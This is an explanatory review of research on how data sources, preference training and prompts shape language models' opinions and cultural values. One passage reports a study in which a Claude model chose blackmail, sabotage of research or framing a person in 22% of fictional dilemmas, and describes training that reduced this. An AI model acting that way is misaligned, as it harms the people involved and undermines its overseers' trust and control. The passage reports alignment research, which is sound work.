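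The researchers replaced the voters' judgment with their own when they reversed the labels. Few people would object to this for many of the pairs, since the chosen answers included sexual and otherwise harmful content. But in one of their examples, one model declined the request and the other wrote a darkly comic interview with a plane crash survivor who hints at having eaten the other passengers. The voter preferred the interview, as a novelist might well have.

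## Does the source of the data change the trained model?

The preferences recorded in a dataset may have a strong effect, a weak effect or no effect on the model that people talk to. The most direct test is to train copies of one model on data from different sources and compare the copies.

Liang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *COIG-CQIA*, ran an early test of this kind in Chinese. They collected 45,173 examples for supervised fine-tuning from 18 sources, including forums, exams and encyclopedias. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2-7B, a small Alibaba model, on each source, and did the same with Llama 2 13B, an American model not designed for Chinese. GPT-4o scored each copy out of 100 on its answers to about 200 test prompts.

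| Source | Content | Examples | Qwen2-7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruozhiba | Jokes and logic traps from a Tieba board | 240 | 83.5 | 42.7 |
| Value items | Examples from COIG's value set | 101 or 1,007 | 72.8 | 39.9 |
| Zhihu | General questions and answers | 5,600 or 8,837 | 63.7 | 26.5 |
| Exams | School and postgraduate exams | 2,000 to 5,100 | 62.9 | 38.0 |
| SegmentFault | Programming questions and answers | 458 | 58.6 | 24.3 |
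| No training | | 0 | 53.7 | 6.9 |
| Douban | Reviews of books, films and television | 3,132 | 47.0 | 22.2 |
| Xiaohongshu | Posts about daily life, travel and products | 1,508 | 36.9 | 16.3 |
| WikiHow | How-to articles | 1,876 | 30.2 | 18.6 |

Some sizes are uncertain because the paper gives two figures for Zhihu and the researchers merged several sources before training. For instance, the value items may include 906 expert-written answers from CValues.

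The scores differ widely, and training on three of the sources left Qwen worse than it was before. But the sources differ in many ways other than who produced them.

### Who wrote the joke forum's answers?

Ruozhiba's users post puns, riddles and questions with a hidden false premise. Liang and colleagues think this wordplay taught the model to reason in several steps. However, the forum supplied only the questions. The researchers took the titles of its 500 most upvoted threads and dropped those that were toxic or didn't work as prompts. For each remaining question, people identified the trap and asked GPT-4 for an answer until it gave a correct one.

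So the 240 checked answers in the most successful forum source came from GPT-4, not from forum users. The judge was GPT-4o, a newer model from the same company. As with COIG-P, much of the gain may reflect the judge's preferences. The forum's jokes could still have helped. To find out, the researchers could have trained a copy of the model on GPT-4's answers to 240 ordinary questions, or on the forum's own replies.

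Zhihu's users wrote the answers in the Zhihu set but had limited control over which ones were kept. Liang and colleagues started with 10 million answers and kept the 2 million that users had given more than 50 upvotes. A filter for sensitive or harmful keywords then cut these to 100,000. Scoring by GPT-4 reduced the set to about 8,000, and human reviewers made the final selection.

Differences in size are another problem. Training went through each set five times in batches of 128, so the model was updated about ten times on Ruozhiba and more than 200 times on Zhihu. Ten updates may be enough to teach a capable model to answer like a chatbot, while hundreds of updates on forum posts can also teach it habits that the judge dislikes. But SegmentFault is nearly as small as Ruozhiba and scored 25 points lower, so small size alone isn't an advantage.

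The maths results suggest that much of the training brought out abilities Qwen already had. Training on Douban's book and film reviews, which don't teach arithmetic, raised its maths score from 46.2 to 81.0, while training on exam questions, most of them from the humanities, raised it only to 49.5. The format of the training data can also hide an ability. After training on Xiaohongshu posts of 500 to 2,000 characters, Qwen's score for rewriting text fell from 53.5 to 12.0.

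When Liang and colleagues grouped the sources, the difference between exams and forums almost disappeared. Training on exam data gave an average score of 75.7 across instruction following, knowledge and reasoning, compared with 75.3 for forums and social media and 75.8 for the two together.

All these scores measure how well a model does a task. The researchers suggest that the value items kept Qwen from leaning towards particular values, but they didn't test its values. Their closest test was a multiple-choice safety test of another model, Yi-6B, which scored 81.3 after training on Ruozhiba, 79.1 on the value items, 77.6 on exams and 75.8 on Zhihu. They give no score for Yi-6B before this training, so we can't tell whether any source made it safer. We also can't infer much from a model's ability to recognize the safe option about what it would say to a 26-year-old who wonders whether to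 leave home.

### Measuring a model's stance

Bhatia and colleagues measured opinions directly. They took 550 questions from PRISM, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and family values. A model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The model's stance on topic T is the average of these estimates:

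v(T) = average of [P(support), P(neutral), P(oppose)]

The effect of a training stage on each of the three parts is its value after the stage minus its value before. A rise of 0.38 in "neutral" means the average probability of a neutral answer rose by 38 percentage points, and "support" and "oppose" together fell by the same amount. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92% of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 answers.

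Fine-tuning the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat and on Alpaca changed its answers about immigration in different ways. WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, raised neutral answers by 0.38, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. Alpaca, which an older OpenAI model produced by expanding 175 tasks written by people into about 52,000 examples, raised neutral answers by only 0.01 and supportive ones by 0.15.

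The two trained models' stances resembled those in their training data. Among the examples related to the test topics, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Neither dataset was designed to teach opinions, so this is good evidence that developers can change a model's stances without meaning to.

It is weaker evidence about the influence of the people who asked the questions. GPT-3.5 wrote WildChat's answers, and it often avoided giving opinions. Of the 500 neutral WildChat examples the researchers checked, 62% were closer to refusals and 38% discussed the subject in a balanced way. The model trained on internet users' questions about immigration mostly learned how GPT-3.5 avoids answering them. Having Alpaca's older model answer WildChat's prompts would help separate the effect of the questions from that of the answers.

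### Are the effects of preference pairs "minimal"?

The same researchers describe the effect of later preference optimization as "minimal". They tested PPO, DPO and SimPO. PPO is the reward-model method used for InstructGPT. SimPO needs no frozen copy of the model and mostly stops adjusting once the chosen answer leads the rejected one by a set margin.

They attribute the small effect to the lack of contrast within ordinary pairs, which they measured as the distance between the stances of the chosen and rejected answers:

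value gap = √[(difference in support)² + (difference in neutral)² + (difference in oppose)²]

If both answers support immigration equally, the model mainly learns from their other differences, such as length or tone.

To widen the gap, the researchers took 9,453 prompts from existing preference datasets and had a large Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each. They trained some models with the supportive answer as the chosen one and others with the labels reversed. The table compares the change in "support" after training on UltraFeedback, an ordinary dataset, with the change after training on the new pairs with support chosen:

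| Topic | PPO, ordinary | PPO, widened | DPO, ordinary | DPO, widened | SimPO, ordinary | SimPO, widened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | −0.01 | +0.07 | +0.84 | +0.11 | +0.43 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.53 | +0.18 | +0.15 |
| Action on climate change | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.44 | +0.27 | +0.24 |

"Minimal" fairly describes PPO's effect on answers about abortion, but not the 0.27 rise in support for climate action after SimPO. That rise is almost twice the 0.15 rise on immigration that the researchers count as an effect of fine-tuning on Alpaca. Part of it may come from the model answering more often. If UltraFeedback rewards helpful answers over evasive ones, a model that stops refusing will look less neutral, even if it hasn't learned a new opinion.

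Widening the gap had a large effect with DPO. With the labels reversed, opposition rose by 0.46 on immigration and 0.90 on abortion, so the same prompts and answers could produce a model that almost always supported abortion or almost always opposed it. With PPO and SimPO, the widened pairs mostly had no more effect than the ordinary ones, assuming training started from the same model in both cases. UltraFeedback is more than six times as large, which may explain part of this.

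The researchers attribute the differences between methods to their mathematics, but the methods also used different settings. DPO's learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was 20 times that of the other methods. PPO also had larger effects in models first fine-tuned on Alpaca, with shifts of up to 0.54. Those results need checking, because the published changes for Llama and Qwen are identical to the last digit, which suggests a copying error.

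On family values, the topic closest to the 26-year-old's question, the model followed the labels less closely. Here "support" means favoring diverse and non-traditional arrangements. DPO training that preferred traditional answers made the model much less neutral, but support rose by 0.18, almost as much as opposition, which rose by 0.20.

Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning also dominates in much larger systems. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* describes two Gemini models that were given supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and no later training. On safety tests, they behaved much like the released versions. The researchers warn against assuming the same of other model families.

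### Dialects, languages and countries

People whose language or opinions are missing from the data may notice its effects most. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared released versions of Llama 2 and Mistral models from before and after fine-tuning and preference optimization.

The dialect test used transcripts of a word-guessing game played by Americans, Indians and Nigerians in their own varieties of English. The model read each transcript up to the correct guess and had to name the secret word. Before fine-tuning, models got only about 5 to 8% right in any dialect. Fine-tuning Mistral into a model called OpenChat raised accuracy by 36.3 percentage points for American English, 27.9 for Nigerian and 20.3 for Indian. Preference optimization changed accuracy much less, though in one case it significantly improved results for American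 English only.

Every group gained, but the largest gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to 17. Training may have revealed some of this gap instead of creating it. A model that can barely play the game will do badly in every dialect, even if it understands one much better than the others.

The results for languages are easier to trace to the data. Tülu 2, one of the chat models, was meant to be trained in English, but 13% of its fine-tuning examples were in other languages. Most of those came from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared chatbot conversations. Tülu improved at answering questions in six of the nine languages tested. Zephyr's fine-tuning data was 99.9% English, and it got significantly worse in six of the nine. Both models got worse in Bengali, which had 71 examples in Tülu's data and none in Zephyr's.

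To measure opinions, Ryan and colleagues used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. For each country, they compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of people who had picked it. Identical distributions score 100%, and distributions with no overlap score 0%.

| Country | Llama 2's extra similarity to the US, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 points | 4.5 points |
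| China | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Nigeria | −2.5 points | 3.5 points |

The other chat models' answers also went from being closer to Nigerians' opinions to being closer to Americans'. Their similarity to Germans' and Australians' opinions, relative to Americans', didn't change significantly. Meta used human judges for Llama 2's chat version, while GPT-4 judged the preference data for the other three, so the shift doesn't require human judges. But the models were also trained on different prompts and answers, with different methods, and comparing the finished versions can't show which of these caused the shift.

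Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model behind the chatbot Starling score answers naming each of 181 countries. For the countries in a Gallup poll, the reward model's ranking correlated with American opinion at 0.93 for the 2017 poll and 0.85 for the 2023 one. GPT-4 had made the judgments that trained this reward model, so the match didn't come from a panel of American judges. A reward model's opinions don't necessarily reach the model it trains, however.

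Yet Starling itself ranked the countries much as it had before preference optimization. The researchers attribute this to its training prompts, which didn't ask for opinions about countries, so the reward model had no chance to reward or punish such opinions. If they are right, the choice of prompts limits how far the judges' views can spread.

### Can opinions travel through neutral conversations?

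Judges might still pass on their opinions indirectly. If people in two countries prefer different styles of answer, and a model associates each style with a set of political views, then training the model on their choices between answers about recipes or homework could affect its answers about immigration.

Researchers tested this possibility in a small experiment with PRISM. They used DPO to train four copies of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on about 600 pairs judged by people in the United States, Britain, Chile or Mexico. They excluded conversations in which participants had been asked to discuss values or controversial subjects, then compared the copies' answers to survey questions with public opinion in the four countries.

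There was no reliable sign that opinions had transferred. All four copies were closer to American and British opinion, with similarity scores of about 0.74, than to Chilean and Mexican opinion, at 0.70 to 0.72. The American and British copies matched their own countries about 0.02 better than they matched the other three on average, but a model that leans towards both countries would show that advantage whoever had trained it. The Chilean and Mexican copies matched their own countries worse than they matched the others.

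The two copies differed slightly more in style. The American copy used more colons and a more varied vocabulary, and the British copy used more questions. These were the only reliable differences among 22 features, and all were small. A classifier that used style to tell the two copies apart was right 53% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing given how much its accuracy varied. Since there was only one copy per country, chance differences between training runs could explain even the difference in colon use.

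This makes a strong indirect effect less likely in a model and dataset of that size, but it can't rule one out in a large model trained on a hundred thousand pairs. A bigger experiment would also need several models per country, to measure how much two models differ when the same people have judged their data.

### Do these changes amount to character?

A model's character consists of tendencies in tone, values and conduct that hold across many prompts. A shift in stance on immigration partly meets that definition. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, stances set by fine-tuning often survived later training. But the test questions asked fairly directly about topics that also appeared in the training data. A model that favors immigration when answering such questions might still screen job applicants the same way as before.

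The clearest test of whether training carries over to distant situations concerns misconduct. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional dilemmas in which a Claude model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to reach its goal. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases. The researchers fine-tuned copies of it on different material:

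| Additional training data | Amount | Misconduct in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that reason about ethics | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger version of the same set | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

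In the advice set, the user is tempted to break a rule and the model only gives advice, whereas the test makes the model itself decide whether to blackmail an engineer. Despite this difference, training on the advice set worked as well on the test as training on 28 times as much data that resembled it. The advice set also did better on a broader check of the model's conduct, while the test-like dilemmas improved behavior only on the test. A developer who looked only at the test would have thought the two methods equally good.

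Results with the advice set also depended heavily on who wrote the answers. A Claude model drafted the prompts and answers, then rewrote both, revising each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. Skipping the prompt rewrite barely changed the misconduct rate, which was 2%, but skipping the answer rewrite raised it to 19%, close to its starting level. The values that carried over were therefore Anthropic's, even though no Anthropic employee wrote the individual answers.

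In one experiment, training on texts about the constitution, together with fiction about AIs that behave well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, improvements from training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. These results are closer to a change of character than any of the stance shifts.

Even so, that character was inconsistent. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Kutasov and colleagues found the same difference in a later released model, Claude Opus 4.5.

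Undesirable traits can also be hard to trace to a source. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that removing fine-tuning examples that show an unwanted trait often does surprisingly little to remove the trait from the model. If that also applies to opinions, a developer couldn't reliably undo a forum's influence by deleting the posts that state its views.

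Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is less optimistic about generalization than the advice experiment might suggest. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues were looking for methods that generalize and found one only after several others had failed.

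Exam questions and forum threads are more like the methods that failed, since nobody selected or rewrote most of them to teach a consistent set of principles. An answer key usually rewards the right choice without requiring a reason, and popular comments may give reasons that contradict each other. So a model fine-tuned on Zhihu's family threads might well tell a 26-year-old what Zhihu's users would say about leaving home, but not reflect their views at all when the same person asks for help writing to their parents.

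## How do models' values fit people in different cultures?

Companies rarely disclose all the data behind their chatbots, so outsiders can't remove the forum posts and retrain a model to see what changes. Instead, researchers usually ask the finished model survey questions and compare its answers with those of people in different countries.

### Measuring the distance between a model and a country

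Many recent studies use the World Values Survey, which covers religion, family, politics and morality. Its latest wave included 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026).

Suppose a survey asks people whether they agree that grown children have a duty to look after their aging parents, and researchers put the same question to a model 100 times. These figures are invented:

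| Answer | Country A | Country B | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| Agree | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| Disagree | 15% | 40% | 45% |
| Strongly disagree | 5% | 20% | 15% |

The answers have an order, so a good measure should treat "strongly agree" as further from "disagree" than "agree" is. The normalized Wasserstein distance does this by comparing running totals. In the model's column, 5% strongly agree, 40% at least agree, and 85% choose one of the first three answers. The distance is the average gap between these totals and the country's:

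distance from A = (|0.05 − 0.40| + |0.40 − 0.80| + |0.85 − 0.95|) / 3 ≈ 0.28

distance from B = (|0.05 − 0.10| + |0.40 − 0.40| + |0.85 − 0.80|) / 3 ≈ 0.03

Identical distributions have a distance of 0, and the maximum is 1, so this model fits country B much better.

Some studies record only one answer from the model to each question. The distance between the model and a country then can't reach zero unless everyone in that country gives the same answer. A model that always said "disagree" would be 0.23 from country B, even though "disagree" is B's most common answer.

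Other studies compare only average answers. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, rescales answers to run from 0 to 1 and averages the squared differences between them. On this measure the United States and Britain are 0.009 apart and Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart, which gives a yardstick for models. But a country split between two extremes can have the same average as one where everybody is in the middle.

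Three earlier studies established the method. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA from American opinion polls and found that models' answers disproportionately reflected the views of left-leaning, educated and wealthy people. With GlobalOpinionQA, Esin Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers with those of whole countries, and found gaps even when they told a model which country to answer for. Yan Tao and colleagues (2024) asked five GPT models ten survey questions and placed them on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which arranges countries by the same two dimensions that Zhang and colleagues used in their survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival to self-expression. The models were near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

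### Which populations do models resemble?

In the most direct follow-up, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the mapping with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten landed in the self-expressive half, and the Chinese models Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-6B were almost as far in that direction as GPT-4o. The models differed much more on the other dimension, where four of the ten fell on the traditional side.

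*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from the two countries. It used a questionnaire about moral priorities and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. All 20 models answered more like Americans. On the survey questions, where similarity was measured from −1 to 1, the models' similarity was about 0.30 higher to individual Americans than to individual Chinese respondents. The gap was only about 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones.

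A few questions contributed most to the gap. The models and the Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable.

Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, reached the opposite conclusion. They asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with 281 statements from a debating website, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". The American and Chinese models differed in the same directions as American and Chinese people do on six cultural dimensions, including individualism and acceptance of hierarchy.

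However, that comparison includes only statements on which the two groups of models disagreed, which makes the groups look further apart than they are. Across all the statements about hierarchy, DeepSeek's average was close to that of Meta's Llama, and Qwen's was close to GPT's. The evidence that models reflect the values of their home countries is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they lean the same way, at least on general social questions.

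Politics may be different. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *C-VARC*, built a collection of Chinese rules of conduct based on the government's "core socialist values". They took scenarios from sources including Zhihu and the *People's Daily*, and added rules from two English-language collections after filtering them. They then wrote 170 scenarios where a Chinese rule and a rule from one of the English-language collections recommend different actions. Averaging the results for each country's models gives these rates of choosing the action that fits the Chinese rule:

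| Theme | Three Chinese models | Four American models |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 84% | 37% |
| Surrogacy | 89% | 59% |
| Prejudice | 91% | 79% |
| Firearms | 91% | 83% |
| Suicide | 97% | 95% |
| Drugs | 100% | 99% |

A Qwen model wrote the scenarios, which may have helped the Qwen model among those tested, but the political gap is large. Haslett and colleagues could easily have missed a gap like this. Their survey data had no Chinese answers to some questions about political regimes and security, so they used only the section on ethical norms. A Chinese model can give fairly American answers about divorce and still give answers that support Beijing's position on Taiwan.

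A model whose values are closer to Americans' than to Chinese people's may still differ greatly from Americans. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) points out that the United States is itself less self-expressive than Australia or the Nordic countries. Which population is closest to a model may depend on the questions asked. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorted survey respondents into five types by their basic personal values, such as independence and novelty. The type closest to current models made up about a tenth of respondents and was most common in South America and Eastern Europe.

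### What changes when the user names a country?

A user can signal a culture by writing in its language or by naming a country. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested both on 101 survey questions with four models that were current early in the year. They started with each model's answer in English with no country named, which was 0.31 to 0.37 away from people's answers on average. They then measured how much closer the model came when they changed the prompt:

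| Model | Local language only | "I am from…" | "Answer as if you are from…" | "How do you think someone from… would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | +0.007 | +0.031 | +0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | +0.018 | +0.019 | +0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.012 | +0.038 | +0.059 | +0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | +0.020 | +0.034 |

Switching language changed the answers by 0.10 to 0.14 on average, but usually did not bring them closer to those of people who speak that language. Someone who writes in Hindi may get a different answer from someone who writes in English, but one that is no closer to what people in India think.

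Asking GPT-5.4 for a prediction closed about ten times as much of the gap as mentioning the user's country did, so the model knew more about other countries' values than it used by default. Models' internal activity also suggests that they have some of this knowledge. *The Culture Within* (2026) found that, in three models, countries with similar internal representations tended to have similar survey answers, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.52.

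Models predicted respondents' answers best on religion and worst on trust in institutions, where GPT-5.4 missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. Older models also tended to understate differences between countries. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), the values they attributed to different countries clustered near the middle of almost every scale. Building a model for one region doesn't guarantee a better fit, since Jais, an Arabic-focused model, predicted Arab respondents' answers worse than all four general models did.

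Haslett and colleagues found similarly small effects. Prompting in Chinese and giving the model a Chinese identity each raised its similarity to Chinese respondents by about 0.04, leaving most of the 0.30 gap.

It isn't obvious that a model should fully match the average views of a user's country. A 26-year-old in Jordan who asks whether to leave home may be asking because they disagree with most Jordanians. An answer based on the national average would then suit that user less well, even though it would be closer to what most people in the country think.

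### Do survey answers measure anything stable?

Critics argue that a model's answers to forced-choice surveys reflect the survey's design more than the model's values. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, identify three assumptions behind these surveys: that a model's answers don't depend on how researchers set up the survey, that if a model fits a culture on a few issues, it will fit on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a culture. In their experiments, they found significant problems with the approach.

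Small technical choices can reverse a conclusion about how well a model's values fit a culture. Libovický had a small Mistral model reason before answering. When the model's answers could vary from run to run, its distance from Americans was 0.022, about the distance between two Western countries. When it always gave its most probable answer, the distance rose to 0.188, far more than the distance between Germany and Iran.

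A model's average answers can also match a population's even when the correlations between its answers are unrealistic. People's answers to different questions tend to be correlated. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society is more likely to think mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický compared these patterns of correlation and found that the populations of different countries were 0.64 to 0.95 apart. The Mistral model was 1.62 away from Americans in the setup where its average answers matched theirs best.

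Nguyen and Ahmad measured the instability with a ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between prompt wordings) / variation between models

The ratio was above 1 for 42% of model-question pairs. Changing only the tone of the instructions, from neutral to friendly or combative, moved one model by 2.4 units on the cultural map, comparable to the distance between some countries.

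This is a strong objection to ranking models or giving one an exact position, but a weaker objection to the shared lean, because the ratio's denominator measures how much models differ from one another, not from people. If every model gave nearly the same answer, the ratio would be high even if that answer were far from what most Egyptians think. The friendly and combative tones also pushed models further towards self-expression on average, so a neutral tone doesn't seem to have created the lean.

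A separate objection is that models may behave differently in conversation than their questionnaire answers suggest. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares questionnaire results with models' likely answers to real users' questions and finds the questionnaires misleading. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), models' questionnaire answers correlated with their choices in realistic scenarios at only 0.3. But the correlation for people was 0.4, so a gap between stated values and choices isn't unique to models.

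*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the map but replaces the survey's direct questions with scenarios on the same themes, then places models on the map according to their responses. This brings the test closer to ordinary use, though someone still has to decide what each choice shows about a model's values.

### Advice, moral verdicts and refusals

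A model's advice on family duties is closer to what users see than its answers to a survey. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave three models ten dilemmas, framed for users from ten countries. In one, an eldest child has a job offer abroad while their aging parents need help at home. Another model scored the advice on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages were between 4.4 and 4.6 for personal autonomy and about 2.8 for family orientation.

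The study's main finding is that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers, with the largest gap in Nigeria and a reversed one in Japan. But the survey figures appear to come from the wrong questions. The study uses question 45 for attitudes to divorce and question 75 for gender roles, but in the World Values Survey's latest wave, those questions are about respect for authority and confidence in universities. Haslett and colleagues list divorce as question 185. Japan's maximum score on "divorce" therefore probably reflects how few Japanese people want greater respect for authority. The reported gaps between the advice and national values, including the reversed one in Japan, aren't reliable.

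The comparisons between languages don't use the survey figures, so this problem doesn't affect them. When the user had named their country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points less individualist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist, with no significant change for GPT-5.4. These effects are small on a five-point scale, and the local-language prompts came from Google Translate. The results suggest that writing in your own language doesn't have one predictable effect on a chatbot's advice.

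Although the models were individualist about family, all three tended to recommend caution over open disagreement when a user was sure that their manager had made a harmful decision. The study didn't measure how direct the models themselves were, only how direct they advised users to be.

Models also differ from people in how harshly they judge. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, gave 13 models 847 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese moral test. The models blamed the writer in 39.6% of the Reddit cases, while the forum blamed the writer in 53.6%. In the Chinese cases, the models blamed the writer 29.7% of the time, although the test's labels put the writer at fault in 50%. Neither benchmark represents the moral views of a whole country.

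Li, Kang and De Bie also varied the language of the story and the language of the model's written reasoning separately. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the language of the reasoning shifted the rate of blame by an average of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the language of the story. Models tended to be more lenient in Chinese. However, the order of their moral priorities, such as avoiding harm before respecting authority, stayed much the same across languages, with an average correlation of 0.88. This stability, even as verdicts changed, is some of the best evidence that models' values are not just noise.

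Refusals are also part of a model's character, but survey distances often leave them out. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked models to predict a country's answers, GPT-5.4 gave a usable answer to about 97% of the questions and Gemini to 79%. Gemini refused most often in Arabic, so a user in Cairo may notice refusals that a table of distances wouldn't show. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused every version of the questions about homosexuality and abortion that Nguyen and Ahmad tried. Haslett and colleagues had to exclude five of their 20 models from one analysis because those models never answered some questions, though more models answered when given a nationality.

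### Where could the shared lean come from?

If Chinese developers drew mainly on Zhihu and Chinese exams, and American developers on Reddit, we might expect their models to differ more than they do. Their similarity is only weak evidence against prompt sources as the main cause of the shared lean, because the sources may overlap more than the developers' locations suggest. Chinese datasets can include translated English prompts, as COIG-P does.

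Haslett and colleagues discuss several other causes. About half of the text on the web is in English, so pretraining may carry English speakers' values into models everywhere. Developers may also train models on other models' outputs. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek did this with GPT models, and American models wrote and judged some of the answers in COIG-P. Training on American models' outputs could explain why Chinese models resemble American ones, but not why the American models had these values.

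The principles that developers write down may also matter, since many train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. On the moral questionnaire, the models and the Americans rated caring for others and preventing harm highest, while Chinese respondents gave these only average ratings. Leaving those questions out would shrink the gap between the two countries by about a third. Training for harmlessness is a plausible explanation for the models' high ratings, but it doesn't obviously explain their answers about casual sex.

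Pretraining text can favor one culture's values without anyone manipulating it, as it would if a web archive held more American advice columns than Chinese ones. This weakens the reason Negru and colleagues give for thinking that values enter mainly during later training, which is that developers are unlikely to have manipulated text on the scale of the web.

Chinese law is a more likely cause of the differences on politics. Since August 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI have required services offered to the public there to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that threatens state power. If the law were the main influence, we'd expect Chinese models to differ most on politics and much less on private morality, which is roughly what the studies found. But censorship has also shaped the Chinese web, so a developer who trained a model on Chinese web text without thinking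 about the law might get a similar result.

Wu, Shen and colleagues show that new training data can shift the values of a model from either country. They turned their rules into training examples and compared them with examples built only from abstract values, such as "patriotism". Training on the rules raised Llama's score on a test of Chinese morality by 12.8 points more than training on the abstract values did, and Qwen's by 3.0 points more. But Zhihu was only one of several sources, and a Qwen model extracted the Chinese rules, so the gain can't be credited to forum users.

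### What do features for government positions show?

Looking inside models can reveal political differences that a survey would miss. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (February 2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They gave both models the same text and trained a small network to describe the models' internal activity with one set of features, some of them reserved for a single model. They then strengthened or weakened individual features and read the models' answers.

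One feature found only in Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made it produce something like propaganda, and weakening the feature made it answer more truthfully. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, which turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority.

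The Party feature appeared in all five versions of the analysis, and the American feature appeared in four. Narrower Qwen features, such as one for Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in only two or three. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political features, and they looked specifically for ones that might cause concern. Most features unique to one model didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior. So the results don't show that politics is the largest difference between the two models.

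Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features came from. The Qwen feature could have come from state media in the pretraining text, fine-tuning to comply with the law, or answers copied from another censored model. They found a similar feature in a DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek had built that model on the base version of Qwen3-8B, so this isn't independent confirmation.

A natural next step would be to look for the feature in a version of Qwen from before its later training. If the feature were already there and affecting the answers, pretraining would be the likely source. The method may need improvement first, because it had trouble separating features when the researchers tried it on versions of the same model from before and after fine-tuning.

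### Comparisons that would isolate the source

Each possible cause needs a comparison in which the others stay fixed:

| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt source | Copies of one model trained on prompts from Zhihu, Reddit or exams, with the same model answering and judging | The copies' values differ by source |
| Pretraining text | One model before and after its later training | The lean is already present before later training |
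| Language | Copies trained on the same examples in careful translation | The copies differ when tested in the same language |
| Written principles | The same prompts and answers, judged under different principles | The copies follow the principles |
| Content law | Versions of one model for users inside and outside China | They differ on politics but not on private morality |
| Other models' outputs | The same prompts, answered by GPT, Qwen or people | The copies resemble whoever wrote the answers |

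Most of these tests need several copies per condition. They should also include open-ended advice and refusals, in more than one wording and language. A university group could run the test of prompt sources with an open model and a few thousand prompts of known origin. To test the effect of the law, researchers would probably need a developer to share two versions of its model and explain what it changed between them.

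## How can developers find out and change whose preferences count?

When one group has cast most of the votes in a dataset, the cheapest remedy is to give the other groups' votes more weight. Recruiting new people costs more, but it can change the questions as well as the votes. Developers can also train a model to tell communities apart, or replace votes with written rules.

### Reweighting the votes

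Survey researchers correct unbalanced samples by giving each person a weight:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

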